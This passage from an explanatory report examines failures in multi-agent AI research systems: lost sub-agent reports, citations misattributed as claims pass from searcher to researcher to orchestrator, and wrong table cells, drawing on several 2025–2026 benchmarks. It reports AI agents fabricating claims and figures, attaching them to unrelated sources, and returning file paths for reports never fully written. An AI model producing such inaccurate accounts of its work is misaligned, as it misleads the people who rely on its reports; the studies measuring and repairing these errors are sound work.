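If the sub-agent wrote the report and then added a closing message, the report still exists. Cursor advises users to open the sub-agent's result card or tell the main agent to read the full report. To prevent a repeat, the brief can require the complete text in the last message, with nothing after it. Cursor also suggests starting the sub-agent directly with a slash command, which runs it in the main conversation, but this gives up the separate context that is the usual reason for having a sub-agent.

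If the system's instructions caused the summary, someone has to change them. The brief can rule out a summary, as the revised one for the growth report does, and the orchestrator needs its own instruction to pass the text on word for word. Neither instruction would switch off a separate summariser like Kindo's. The reply to SeccoMaracuja proposed a stricter arrangement, in which the developer turns the sub-agent into a tool with the setting `return_direct=True`. The tool's output then goes straight to the user and the main agent stops, so it can't rewrite the text, but it also can't check it or combine it with other parts.

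If the sub-agent never wrote the report, the orchestrator has to find out what stopped it. Claude Fast tells its agents to stop when they are refused permission and to put the refusal in the first line of their report. It says that previously invisible problems then took two minutes to fix. In Claude Code's team mode, developers can also attach a program that runs whenever an agent marks a task complete. If the program finds no report, it can block the completion and send feedback, according to Anthropic.

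Inspectra uses a similar program. When a sub-agent's output is missing, the program writes an empty record in the correct format and adds a note about the failure. This keeps the system running, but the gap is visible only if the next stage reads the note. Otherwise, an empty list of flaws could still be taken to mean that none were found.

### Delivering the text as a file

A file avoids most of the points at which a report can get lost or shortened. For the growth report, it could work like this:

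1. The brief names a file, and the sub-agent saves each section there as soon as it is finished.
2. The final message contains only the file's path, the length of each section and a list of anything unfinished.
3. A program copies the text from the file into the final document.

With the report in a file instead of the messages, a closing message does no harm, and a summariser can shorten that message without changing the report. If the connection fails after six sections, those six are still on disk. For large reports, Kindo also recommends saving the document in storage such as Google Drive and including a pointer to it in the reply. Noumi and colleagues advise keeping any fact that must last to the end of a run in a store and rereading it word for word at every step, so that the compression formula no longer applies to it.

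Having sub-agents save their reports to files has practical limits. In Claude Code, the built-in sub-agents for exploring code and planning can't write files. A sub-agent that works in an isolated copy of the project may save the report where the orchestrator doesn't look for it. If two sub-agents are given the same path, one can overwrite the other's text, so each needs its own file.

The orchestrator may still shorten the text if it opens the file and writes the final document itself, which also puts the whole report into its context. Copying the file with a program prevents both, but the report can then reach the user without the orchestrator having read it.

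A sub-agent that returns a file path may still have saved only a three-sentence summary under the right name, or never created the file. A program can catch both problems by checking that the file exists and is complete. Those checks would not catch a wrong figure in a full-length report, such as Chile's growth rate in Kenya's row, and copying the file would preserve the error.

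## How does a claim end up credited to the wrong source?

A sub-agent's report can be complete and still cite pages that don't support its claims. A claim and its citation are separate pieces of text, so every agent that rewrites the claim before passing it on has to keep the right citation with it. Sometimes an agent drops the citation or replaces it with one from a neighboring sentence.

### Real sources and invented ones

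Wrong citations were common in the research agents of 2025. In *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave 100 research questions derived from published literature reviews to OpenAI's and Google's deep research agents and to four ordinary models with search tools. GPT-4o then compared each cited statement with the page it cited. The page supported the statement in 78.9 per cent of cases for OpenAI's agent and 72.9 per cent for Google's. With simple search tools, o3, the model behind OpenAI's agent, reached only 31.4 per cent.

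Li and colleagues also examined some failures by hand. In one report, OpenAI's agent credited "Kulkarni et al. (2025)" with a way of training models to write database queries, in which the model receives a reward of 1 if the query returns the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The linked paper is real and describes a reward scheme for such queries, but none of its authors is named Kulkarni. Someone named Kulkarni had published a paper on the same subject, but the report didn't cite it. The researchers suspect that the model confused the two papers because its training data included similar material.

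In another report, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a system that counts bus passengers from video and linked to a nonexistent page on ResearchGate, a site where researchers share papers.

Anyone who clicks on the ResearchGate link sees the problem at once, but the link in the Kulkarni case opens a relevant paper, so a reader would have to compare its list of authors with the report. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) argues that checking whether a source exists logically comes first, though a claim can still be wrongly credited to a source that exists. When *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared 14 models, the links mostly worked and led to relevant pages, while factual support for the claims was the weakest of the three qualities measured.

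Sometimes the agent has read a page that supports the claim but cites a different one. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, measured how often this happens, which neither MAST nor DEFT does. They split each agent's text into single claims and checked every claim that had a citation against the documents cited. If those documents didn't support the claim, the researchers checked it against everything the agent had retrieved. They called the claim misattributed if another retrieved document supported it, and fabricated if none did.

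| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims |
| :- | :- | :- |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% |

Salesforce's agent, the only open-source one, fabricated less than most but misattributed far more than any other. All these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions on which two other agents had hallucinated most and added 25 that have no answer. But the percentages include claims without a citation, which can't count as misattributed, so the misattribution rate among cited claims would be higher.

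### One figure passes through three agents

Many research systems divide the work among three agents. A searcher finds and condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the searcher's results, and an orchestrator writes the final report from the notes. The following case is invented. Vietnam's statistics office reports on its page that foreign companies invested 25 billion dollars in the country in 2025, but it gives no growth rate. A newspaper reports that foreign investment rose by 9 per cent that year.

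| Agent | Text it passes on | Source it cites |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Searcher | Foreign companies invested $25 billion in Vietnam in 2025. | Statistics office |
| Searcher | Foreign investment in Vietnam rose by 9 per cent in 2025. | Newspaper |
| Researcher | Foreign companies invested $25 billion in Vietnam in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before. | Statistics office |
| Orchestrator | Foreign investment in Vietnam grew by 9 per cent in 2025. | Statistics office |

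In the note, the researcher merges two sentences and keeps only one of their two citations. The remaining citation, to the statistics office, is correct for the 25 billion dollars but not for the growth rate. The orchestrator then uses only the growth rate and copies the citation unchanged.

A reader who follows the link finds an official page on the right subject, country and year, but no growth rate. The orchestrator couldn't have noticed the problem from the note, because nothing in it shows that the 9 per cent came from somewhere else.

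*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrong citation from a real run. A researcher agent had read that large investors linked to public pensions hold 6 to 7 per cent of their assets in infrastructure. The figure came from several documents, but the agent's note cited only an OECD report that didn't support it. The orchestrator copied the figure and the citation into the final report.

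### Testing a sentence against an agent's own inputs

The usual measure of citation quality in long reports is citation recall, the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. It compares the final report with the original pages, so it can show that the sentence about Vietnam is wrong but not which agent made the mistake.

Hirsch and colleagues therefore test each agent separately. They collect everything an agent received and everything it wrote, then compare its sentences with those inputs alone. The test assumes that the inputs are true and correctly cited, so an agent doesn't get the blame for an error it inherited. GPT-5 mini makes the judgements in five steps:

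1. It copies out, word for word, all the passages in the inputs that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it even when combined, the error is a *hallucination*.
2. It works out which citations belong to each passage, since one citation may cover a whole paragraph.
3. It considers only the passages that have a citation. If these no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
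4. It identifies the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is *uncited output*.
5. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence too. If these no longer support the sentence, the error is *insufficient citations*.

A sentence that passes every step is correct. To make sure the model doesn't invent its evidence, the procedure checks that the copied passages occur in the inputs and retries any failed extraction.

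In the invented case, the researcher's sentence fails at step 5 because it relies on the newspaper passage without citing the newspaper. The orchestrator's sentence passes. It would have been a hallucination if the orchestrator had written 19 per cent, and an uncited output if it had left out the citation. If the researcher's note had contained no citation, the orchestrator would have been wrong to use it, an error called uncited input reliance.

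The researchers give two real examples from AI-Q, a research system by the chipmaker Nvidia. In one report, its orchestrator repeated what Berkshire Hathaway had written in 1992 about keeping its major holdings but dropped the researcher agent's citation of that year's shareholder letter, making this an uncited output. In another, the orchestrator stated that central banks hold one part of their reserves for 10 months on average and another part for 27. The researcher agent had taken these figures from one World Bank document, but the orchestrator credited them to a different one, which counted as insufficient citations in the test.

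Of the four errors, insufficient citations is the closest to misattribution, though a cited hallucination is also credited to a page that doesn't contain it. An uncited output isn't credited to any source, and a reader can at least see that.

#### How far can one trust the labels?

"Hallucination" here means only that the agent's inputs don't fully support a sentence, which may still be true. In one case, AI-Q's orchestrator added two points about Japanese food consumption that weren't in its inputs, but the page it cited does discuss some of this material. The points may have come from the model's training.

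Step 5 can also be too strict. If a note credits a claim to two pages that each fully support it, and the report cites only one, the reader still has an adequate source. But the sentence fails the test because the other citation is missing.

To check the automatic test's labels, two annotators independently classified 50 sentences from AI-Q (kappa 0.71), and a third settled their disagreements. The test gave exactly the same label as the annotators in 76 per cent of cases (kappa 0.62), and agreed with them 75 per cent of the time on which input sentences supported the one they were judging. So about one label in four may be wrong, and the labels for the other two systems in the study were not checked this way.

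### From the final report back to the agent at fault

Hirsch and colleagues trace errors back from the sentences in the final report whose cited pages don't support them. For each sentence, they run the local test on the orchestrator first. If it finds an error, they attribute the error to the orchestrator and stop. Otherwise, they use the passages the test identified as the basis for the sentence, and run the same test on the agent that wrote them. They continue until they find an error or reach an original web page.

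For the sentence about Vietnam, the orchestrator passes, the trace moves to the researcher's note, and the test finds insufficient citations there.

Some errors start earlier, in the search service. In one AI-Q run, it returned a claim that a new US Space Force office would put its tracking data into shared databases, though none of the retrieved pages stated this. The researcher repeated the claim and attached the URLs of real articles. The orchestrator summarised the researcher's note and kept the citations. Both agents passed the local test because they had reported their inputs accurately.

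Rewriting can also make an invented claim harder to spot. Another researcher made up a procedure for scheduling changes in the size of a Google computing cluster, including command options that don't appear in the documentation it cited. The orchestrator reduced this to a general remark about scheduled limits and kept the citation. A programmer who tried the invented commands would soon notice that they didn't work, but couldn't test the vaguer remark that way.

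In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 2,790 runs by agents using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found the same habit of reusing unsupported claims as established facts. Of the runs with a correct final answer, 36.9 per cent still contained a process error. The researchers also asked models to read a whole log and find the first error, and the best combination of model and method succeeded in 24.1 per cent of cases. Judging one sentence against one agent's inputs is easier, which is probably a good reason to trace an error one agent at a time.

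The trace requires a complete record of what every agent read and wrote. An orchestrator that receives only final messages doesn't have that record, so the method is suited to developers who can open the logs. The researchers also had to write a separate program for each system to extract the records.

### Which agents make the mistakes?

The study covers AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which were the top three open-source systems on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026. Each system wrote reports on the same 20 English tasks from that benchmark, and the researchers sampled up to ten sentences per agent from each task. MS-Agent has a fourth agent, the reporter, which drafts the report before the orchestrator edits it.

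| System | Agent | Model | Tested outputs with a mistake | Share of final-report errors |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summaries of several pages | Tavily search service | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, excerpts from one page | Tavily search service | 3.8% | – |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% | 52.6% |
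| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% | – |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% | – |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, excerpts from one page | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% | – |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | – |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summaries of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% | – |

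Agents made few mistakes when they condensed a single document, partly because some errors can hardly occur there. An excerpt repeats the page's own words, so the researchers test only whether it has lost important context. A summary of one page has only one possible source, so the agent can't confuse it with another.

The 62.0 per cent for AI-Q's summaries of several pages suggests that misattribution starts when a model combines sources. But different models wrote the summaries in the three systems, so the number of pages isn't the only difference between them.

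The kind of error also varied between agents. Hallucinations made up 79 per cent of the mistakes by AI-Q's researcher, so about 56 of every 100 sampled sentences in its notes went beyond what it had read. They made up 31 per cent of the mistakes by AI-Q's orchestrator, and the sample from MS-Agent's orchestrator contained none.

Hirsch and colleagues think the strength of the model is a plausible explanation. AI-Q and MS-Agent use their strongest models as orchestrators and weaker ones for the agents below them. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model everywhere, and hallucinations account for most of the mistakes at every stage. They make up 95 per cent of the errors in its final reports, where the orchestrator often invents a precise statistic and attributes it to a source.

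This explanation is untested, because the systems also differ in other ways and nobody ran one of them with the same strong model in every role. Also, none of the models in the study is among the newest.

MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cite the agents' internal notes instead of the original sources. The agents store evidence in numbered notes and cite these to one another with markers such as "Note: 02e74b". They can open the notes and find the web addresses, but the markers mean nothing to someone reading the report. The researchers ignore such markers when they score a report, so a correct claim can fail because the orchestrator never replaced the marker with the note's source.

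### Why 30.9 and 84.7 per cent are compatible

AI-Q's orchestrator made errors in 30.9 per cent of its sampled sentences, a much lower rate than the researcher's, yet 84.7 per cent of the errors in the final reports were traced to the orchestrator. These figures are compatible because they are shares of different totals.

AI-Q's citation recall was 58.7 per cent, so about 41 of every 100 sentences that needed a citation failed. If each failure had a single origin, the orchestrator's 84.7 per cent share would be about 35 sentences, and other agents would account for about 6. The orchestrator's error rate would then be about 35 per cent, close to the 30.9 per cent in the separate sample.

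The researcher has mistakes in 70.8 per cent of its sentences but accounts for few of the final errors. One reason is that the orchestrator leaves out much of what the researcher writes. Another is that the trace starts at the report and stops at the first mistake it meets. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the figure's citation, the error is attributed to the orchestrator and the trace never reaches the researcher.

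The rules can also count one agent's mistake as another's. When a researcher omits a citation, its error is classed as an uncited output. If the orchestrator then uses that sentence, its own error is classed as uncited input reliance, and the trace stops there. This makes sense if the orchestrator should reject uncited material, but it means that better notes from researchers could prevent some of the errors in the orchestrator's 84.7 per cent.

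The 84.7 per cent is not a measure of misattribution either. Of the errors traced to AI-Q's orchestrator, 48 per cent were uncited output, 30 per cent were hallucinations, and the remaining 22 per cent or so were insufficient citations and uncited input reliance.

### Citing a source through its summary

An agent can also cite a source it has never opened. This happens when it reads a summary that credits a claim to a page, then repeats the claim and cites the page instead of the summary it read.

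*The Interface Is Downstream* (Ouilhet Olmos, 2026) gives an example from Alicia, a personal assistant that works with its builder's notes. Alicia wrote that courage requires feeling the body's fear signal, and cited a note on a book by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. Alicia hadn't retrieved that note, which doesn't mention courage. The idea came from a summary Alicia had written earlier, which linked to the note.

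One reviewer classed 20 of 33 citations in Alicia's answers as relayed in this way. The reviewer could inspect the credited source for 15 of the 20, and the source fully supported the claim in only 2 of those 15. This example comes from one person's system and one reviewer, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describes a related effect called "attribution laundering", in which people take a claim's agreement with the summary as evidence that it agrees with the sources. Mody had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer 944 questions from summaries of web passages and cite them. The citations had a precision of 0.86 out of 1 when scored against the summaries, but 0.12 when scored against the original passages.

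The real gap may be smaller. One entailment model (a model that judges whether one text supports another) both searched for the original passages and scored the citations, and nobody checked its judgements against people's. The summaries didn't list their sources, and the model accepted a passage as a source only if that passage supported the summary text on its own. A summary that combines two passages, as the researcher's note on Vietnam does, could therefore fail this test even though the two passages together support it.

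When the model answered from extracted sentences, each still linked to its origin, precision was 0.49 against both the extract and the original. That is far below 0.86 but close to the 0.51 the model reached with the full passages, so extraction itself did little harm to the citations. The comparison between summaries and extracts isn't quite even, because the summaries were 8 per cent as long as the originals and the extracts were 26 per cent as long.

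Such links are harder to maintain once agents paraphrase. Tracing a single claim through summaries, stored memories and messages between agents is an open problem, according to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026).

### Two repairs for AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues used their results to make two small changes to AI-Q, which they tested separately on 50 tasks.

The first change replaced the researcher's written notes with the original excerpts from the pages those notes cited, so each piece of text the orchestrator received came from a single source. In the Vietnam case, it would have received the 25 billion dollar and 9 per cent figures separately, each with its own address.

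The second added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Excerpts instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction about citations | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

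Citation precision measures whether the report's citations support the sentences they are attached to. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors. Both changes raised citation recall by about five percentage points without noticeably changing the quality of the reports.

The gains in recall are only slightly larger than the standard errors, so chance could account for much of them. All versions worked on the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would be a better test than comparing averages. The 6.5-point gain in precision from the excerpts is more convincing, but about 30 per cent of the claims that needed support from a cited source still lacked it.

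The researchers also repeated the trace after adding the instruction. Uncited output fell from 48 to 13 per cent of the orchestrator's errors, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70 to 60 per cent, so the other two kinds must have made up a larger share than before. The orchestrator may have started citing a source for almost every sentence, but not always one that supported the whole sentence. The remaining errors could then be harder to find for someone who checks reports by looking for sentences without a source.

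The researcher's share of the final errors rose from 14.8 to 23.0 per cent. A fall in the orchestrator's errors raises every other agent's share, so this increase doesn't mean that the researcher's notes got worse.

Excerpts give the orchestrator more to read, and the notes are meant to spare it from reading long source texts. A compromise would be to keep the notes but attach the supporting excerpt and its address to each claim. The revised brief for the growth report already requires this in its table, but none of these experiments tested the combination.

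### When a number exists but belongs elsewhere

A claim can be credited to the wrong source even without a chain of agents. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) manually checked 256 numbers from 18 research papers written by AI agents that had run the experiments themselves, comparing the numbers with the agents' own files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run than the paper claimed.

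A useful automatic check has to look for each number in the source that the report names, next to words that show what the number measures. In this study, only searching the files for each number in the paper would have accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the misattributed numbers. That search would also accept the 9 per cent for Vietnam, which is in the searcher's results but not on the statistics office's page.

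When Hirsch and colleagues traced AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, they covered only sentences in running text and excluded tables. Their error rates therefore don't include mistakes such as a growth rate placed in the wrong country's row.

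## Why can a table have every row and still be wrong?

A number in a table gets its meaning from its position. In the growth report, 5.1 refers to Kenya's growth only because it is in Kenya's row and the growth column. When an agent rewrites a table, a number can lose its country, year or unit even if every digit stays correct, just as a rewritten sentence can lose its source.

Compiling a table therefore involves two jobs: finding the right set of rows, and filling each row with values that belong to it. Researchers usually score both with F1, which combines precision (the share of returned items that are correct) and recall (the share of required items that came back):

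F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the invented example, the sub-agent returned eleven of the twelve countries and no others. Precision is 1.00 and recall 0.92, so the set of rows scores 0.96. But Chile and Kenya have each other's rates, so only nine rows are entirely correct. With a precision of 9/11 and a recall of 9/12, whole rows score 0.78.

### Right rows, wrong cells

*Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) measured the two jobs separately with 228 questions in Korean, each of which asks for a complete table. One question asks who won in each of 17 provinces and cities in the 2018 and 2022 local elections, along with the winner's party, age and vote share, and the turnout. The correct table has 34 rows, one for each place in each election. The results page names the winners, but their ages are on other pages.

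Twenty models each worked as a single agent that could search the web and open pages, with one attempt per question and up to thirty steps. A program then graded the tables with some tolerance for format. For example, it accepted a year in place of a full date and numbers within 5 per cent of the correct value.

| Model | Set of rows (F1) | Cells in matched rows | Whole rows (F1) | Tables entirely correct |
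| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8 | 74.3 | 53.7 | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.1 | 75.5 | 52.9 | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.2 | 65.6 | 45.9 | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.4 | 63.9 | 45.0 | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82.3 | 55.9 | 33.3 | 5.7% |
| Solar-Open-2-preview | 44.0 | 33.3 | 24.4 | 9.7% |

Jeong also reran GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 mini with more detailed scoring. GPT-5.5 scored 85 for precision and 86 for recall on finding the right set of rows, so it added about as many wrong rows as it missed correct ones. For whole rows, precision and recall fell to between 25 and 37 across the three models. These figures come from a separate run, so they don't match the table above.

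The strong models fail mostly on individual cells. In 66 per cent of tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 got the set of rows essentially right but had at least one wrong cell. It got the set substantially wrong in another 18 per cent, and only 16 per cent of its tables were entirely correct. Weaker models often failed earlier. GPT-5.4 nano and DeepSeek-Chat had the wrong set of rows in about half of their tasks. Solar-Open-2-preview, from Jeong's own employer Upstage, returned a readable table only 63 per cent of the time. It often searched at length and then substituted prose for the table.

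Tables with more rows were not harder to complete. Averaged over all models, the whole-row score was 35.4 for tables of 8 to 15 rows and 35.0 for tables of more than 30, though no table had more than 46. Scores fell as tables gained columns and needed two names to identify a row, such as a province and an election. GPT-5.4 mini dropped from 42.6 on the easy tables to 18.8 on the hard ones, and GPT-5.5 from 58.9 to 48.1. A table of thirty countries with two columns may therefore be safer to request in a brief than one of ten countries with seven.

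Language models built the tables in the answer key, and Jeong kept a column if a second lookup agreed with at least 60 per cent of its values. A native speaker checked only a sample. Some cells marked wrong may therefore be right, so even a perfect agent might score below 100.

### Wrong, or only spelled differently?

A strict program can also reject a correct answer because of its wording. To see how often this happened, Jeong had GPT-5.4 mini recheck the rejected names, places and free text. It could accept "Gangwon Chuncheon" for "Chuncheon, Korea", but not a different city.

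The judge accepted 35 per cent of the rejected cells of these kinds from GPT-5.5, compared with 9 per cent of those from the much weaker K-EXAONE. But whole-row scores rose by only 0.8 to 4.9 points. A row still fails if even one other cell is wrong, and the judge didn't review numbers or dates.

Of the 796 remaining errors that Jeong classified, 597 named a different place or entity, such as another person, and 164 gave a wrong value. The exact shares are uncertain because the judge was a small model that also graded answers from models in its own family. But spelling differences can't explain most of the gap between finding the rows and filling them correctly.

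### How cell errors add up

Small error rates add up across the cells of a row, as they did across the agents in the simulated company. If each of six cells is correct with a probability of 0.85 and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole row is correct is

0.85⁶ ≈ 0.38

The same calculation works for a whole table. Twelve rows of six cells make 72 cells, all of which have to be right:

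| Chance that a cell is correct | Row of six cells entirely correct | Table of 72 cells entirely correct |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 85% | 38% | less than 0.001% |
| 95% | 74% | 2% |
| 99% | 94% | 49% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 93% |

Real errors are rarely independent, and their arrangement affects how many rows are correct. A complete growth table with a rate, a year and a source for each of twelve countries has 36 cells. If twelve cells are wrong, cell accuracy is 67 per cent. No row is correct if those errors come from the sub-agent using the wrong year throughout, but eight rows are correct if the errors fill the other four.

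Jeong's results suggest that errors tend to cluster in certain rows or tables. The benchmark has about 3.4 cells to fill per row, and GPT-5.5 got 74.3 per cent of the cells right in the rows it matched. If errors were independent, about 36 per cent of its rows would be entirely correct, but its actual score was 53.7. The comparison is rough because the tables vary in width and the scores are averages over tables. Still, it makes sense to check the rest of a row and table after finding one wrong cell.

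### Misreading a table that is already there

An agent that fills a table from the web may get a cell wrong because it never found the right page. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, removed this possibility by putting the table in the model's context. They then counted "data referencing errors", which are failures to locate and repeat information from the input correctly. There are two types:

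- *Incorrect citation*: the model repeats a value wrongly, invents one, or takes it from the wrong row or column. "Citation" here means quoting a table value, not linking to a source.
- *Omitted information*: the model leaves out part of the table that the task requires. In one example, it listed every row except the one for 23 October.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked for these errors in both the models' written reasoning and their answers. It was given the correct answer to each question because the response it was judging sometimes misled it otherwise. In a manual check, 92.67 per cent of its verdicts were accurate.

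The table shows results for WTQ, a set of questions about tables. Critic-4B is a small model that the researchers trained to detect the errors.

| Model | Responses with at least one error | The same, with Critic-4B | Correct final answers, without the critic |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.7% | – | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 10.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.2% | – | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.5% | – | 57.8% |
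| Distill-Qwen-7B | 46.0% | 30.6% | 49.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46.5% | 36.9% | 55.7% |

These are small or older models, and the leading models of 2026 would probably do better, but the pattern of errors is still informative. Nearly half of Qwen3-8B's responses with a data referencing error reached the right final answer, so checking only the final answers would not have revealed those errors. In a commissioned table, every cell is part of the answer, so the same kind of error would make the table wrong.

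Telling Qwen3-8B not to omit, misquote or invent anything lowered its error rate only from 14.0 to 12.5 per cent. The rate also varied with the table's format, from 14.0 per cent with JSON to 14.3 with Markdown and 17.5 with CSV. Training a model to answer table questions didn't solve the problem. Table-R1-Zero-7B answered 76.1 per cent of questions correctly, up from 43.3 for the model it was based on, but its error rate was slightly higher, at 19.3 per cent compared with 17.6.

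Once a model had misread a value, it often repeated the error instead of going back to the table. Yang and colleagues also saw fewer errors in preliminary tests when they increased the model's attention to the table just before it used a value. The study of skipped chapters included no direct intervention of this kind, but Yang and colleagues didn't test theirs on a larger scale.

#### How much does a critic help?

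The critic reads a response one segment at a time. If it detects an error, the model rewrites the segment, up to eight tries. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the critic, this raised accuracy by as much as 12 percentage points, for Distill-Qwen-7B on the TableBench benchmark. But that critic had the correct answers, which nobody has for a new table, so the researchers treat this result as an upper bound.

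Critic-4B works without the answers. It detected errors with an average F1 of 78.2, up from 69.5 before training. On WTQ, it raised Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy from 49.5 to 54.0 per cent, but Qwen3-8B's only from 77.1 to 78.3.

False alarms would be more common in practice than you would expect from this F1, because half of the test segments contained an error. Suppose the critic catches 78 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 22 per cent of correct segments. If 14 in 100 segments contain an error, it raises about 30 alarms, of which only 11 are justified. This is tolerable when an alarm only triggers another attempt, but less so when a person has to check each one.

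The same model often got the segment right on another try, so many of these errors are lapses rather than a lack of ability. An orchestrator could therefore ask for doubtful rows again, but it would have to give the critic the source table.

### Errors that still look plausible

Some table errors are obvious to a reader and others are almost invisible. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, rated them for documents that software converts from page images into text. They call an error "critical" if it can mislead a reader and "major" if it leaves a visible gap. The ratings are the judgement of staff at LlamaIndex, which sells such software, and not a measurement of what readers notice. They also transfer well to tables that a sub-agent compiles, as these versions of the growth table show:

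| Error | Example in a growth table | Rating | Does it look wrong? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Values shifted by one row | Chile has Egypt's rate, Egypt has Ghana's, and so on | Critical | No |
| Values swapped between rows | Chile and Kenya have each other's rates | Critical | No |
| Column headers swapped | Inflation appears under "Growth", and growth under "Inflation" | Critical | Rarely, if both columns contain similar percentages |
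| Wrong year in a header | Rates for 2024 appear under "2025" | Critical | No |
| Empty cell skipped | Peru's 2025 rate moves left into its empty cell for 2024 | Critical | Sometimes, because the last cell is now empty |
| Two rows merged | One row is called "Chile Egypt" and its rate reads "2.4 4.2" | Major | Yes |

Merging two rows leaves the table visibly one row short. With the other errors, the table still has all twelve countries, and every number comes from the sources. Searching the sources for each number would therefore find it, as it did for the misplaced figures in the AI-written research papers.

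The number of rows to check depends on the error. A shift affects every row, so comparing any one row with its source will usually reveal it. A swap affects only two rows, so someone who checks three of the twelve at random would miss the swap between Chile and Kenya about 55 per cent of the time.

Such errors can also arise before the sub-agent reads the table. If the conversion software shifts the rows of a scanned table, the sub-agent may faithfully copy the shifted rows. The newest models read tables on a page fairly well. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.1 out of 100 for tables in *ParseBench-2*, and LlamaIndex's own best product scored 94.6.

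### Does it help to divide a large table?

Among the main studies of tables here, only *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested delegation, and it tested single agents too. Jeong, whose design follows *WideSearch*, tested only single agents. Yang and colleagues tested single models with the table supplied, and *ParseBench-2* tests document conversion. The 200 questions in *WideSearch*, in English and Chinese, require much larger tables. One asks for every Taylor Swift concert from 2010 to May 2025, which takes 533 rows. The English answers average 939 cells.

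Seven models from 2025 worked on the questions first alone and then as a main agent that could write prompts for sub-agents. Whole-row F1 rose with sub-agents for all seven, by 2.2 to 6.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4 gained the most, from 31.7 to 38.5. But hardly any tables were entirely correct. OpenAI's o3 had the highest share of fully correct tables, at 4.5 per cent alone and 5.1 per cent with sub-agents.

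The gain may have come from more searching rather than from dividing the work. With sub-agents, Claude Sonnet 4 made 28 searches per question instead of 8 and opened more than three times as many pages. A single agent that searched as much might have done equally well, or it might have run out of context.

The low share of perfect tables is less surprising given their size. If each cell had a 99.9 per cent chance of being correct, independently of the others, a table of 939 cells would be perfect only 39 per cent of the time. People working alone, with any tools they liked, got 20 per cent of the tables entirely right.

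Wong and colleagues found that recall was clearly lower than precision, so their agents erred mostly by missing information. Jeong found recall and precision about equal for sets of rows. The newer models may be better at completing a set, but Jeong's tables are also far smaller, averaging 64 cells to fill. The two benchmarks' "Item F1" scores can't be compared to find out which explanation is right, because Wong and colleagues count cells and Jeong counts rows.

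The *WideSearch* scores date from 2025 and are a poor guide to the newest models' performance. Researchers still use its questions, for example to test the multi-agent system *WideSeek-R1* (2026). On *DeepWideSearch* (2025), a harder benchmark that also requires deep reasoning, agents succeeded in only 2.39 per cent of tasks on average.

#### What this means for sub-agents

A sub-agent compiling a table works under much the same conditions as one of Jeong's agents, with a written request, search tools and one attempt. Its table will probably also have most of the right rows but too many wrong cells. A sub-agent with a faulty brief could do worse, because the benchmark's questions are complete and precise.

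Merging can also introduce errors, because an orchestrator that combines several returned tables has to read values from its context and put them in the right place. Yang and colleagues tested a similar task, but their error rates don't apply directly because their models were smaller and mostly answered questions instead of copying tables. If a program joined the tables by country, the orchestrator wouldn't have to copy the values itself.

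Delegation doesn't always help. Sub-agents improved the large tables in *WideSearch*, but GPT-5 did much worse when it was forced to delegate while finding the growth rates of just four countries. Extra searches may help more with a large table.

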